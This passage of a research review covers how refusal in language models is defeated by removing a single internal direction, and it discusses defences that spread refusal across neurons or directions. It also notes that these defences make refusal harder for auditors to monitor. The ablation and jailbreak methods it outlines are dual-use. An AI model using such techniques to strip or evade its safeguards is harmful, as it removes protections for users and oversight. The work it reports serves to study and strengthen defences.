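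Some approaches keep some of each benefit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a closed model on filtered data and give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. A filtered model can still use knowledge it is given, which is usually a limitation of filtering but is useful here. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can release one version without those weights and keep another for trusted users.

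### Would spreading refusal make it sturdier?

If refusal is vulnerable because it depends on one narrow signal, an obvious remedy is to spread it through the network, but spreading it across attention heads is not enough if they all contribute to the same direction. Single heads have weaker effects in larger models, yet removing that direction still stops most refusals because it cancels every head's contribution at once.

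Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, spread refusal across more neurons. They switched off the 8,000 or so neurons that contributed most to refusal, along with a random 15% of the rest, trained the model to refuse without them, and then switched them all back on. In the most severe pruning test, the original Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, compared with 245 after ordinary safety training and 9 after this method. Scores on reasoning and arithmetic tests did not fall, but those tests don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

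Coalson and Hong trained models to spread refusal over several directions. They found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it, trained the model to refuse without it, and repeated this ten times, each time removing all the directions found so far. The average rate of harmful replies across the six kinds of jailbreak fell to 1.6%. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but that defence also made models refuse more harmless requests. The over-refusal comparison somewhat favours Coalson and Hong's method, because they trained on 200 XSTest prompts and tested on other prompts from the same set.

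In the retrained Llama-3 8B, removing all ten directions raised harmful replies only from 0 to 1%, which is unsurprising because the last round of training had taught the model to withstand exactly this. A variant of the training removed only the newest direction in each round. The resulting model also acquired several directions that could cause refusal, but removing all ten raised its harmful replies to 97%. Having many refusal directions therefore doesn't make a model robust unless each can work without the others.

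#### The cost to auditing

The same experiment shows that auditors could lose the ability to track refusal. The first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so an auditor could monitor them, but the last five were almost inactive on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds of training produced refusal by nonlinear means that a search for directions cannot detect. An auditor who removed every known direction would find that the model still refused and would not know why.

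Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off as a trilemma. None of their three training methods produced refusal that was at once spread out, separable from general ability and correctable through small edits. In the preference-trained Gemma, many components contributed about equally to refusal, and steering a single attention head made over-refusal worse. Steering whole layers reduced over-refusal, so the model could be corrected, though not easily through one head. The study covered only three methods on three models of similar size, so its results don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable.

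In tests so far, spreading refusal over independent directions makes it more robust but also harder to audit. These directions may still share inputs, however, and extra directions help little when the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful. Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions in Llama-3 8B at once, by 10 to 58%, as they would if the five depended partly on the same recognition of harm.
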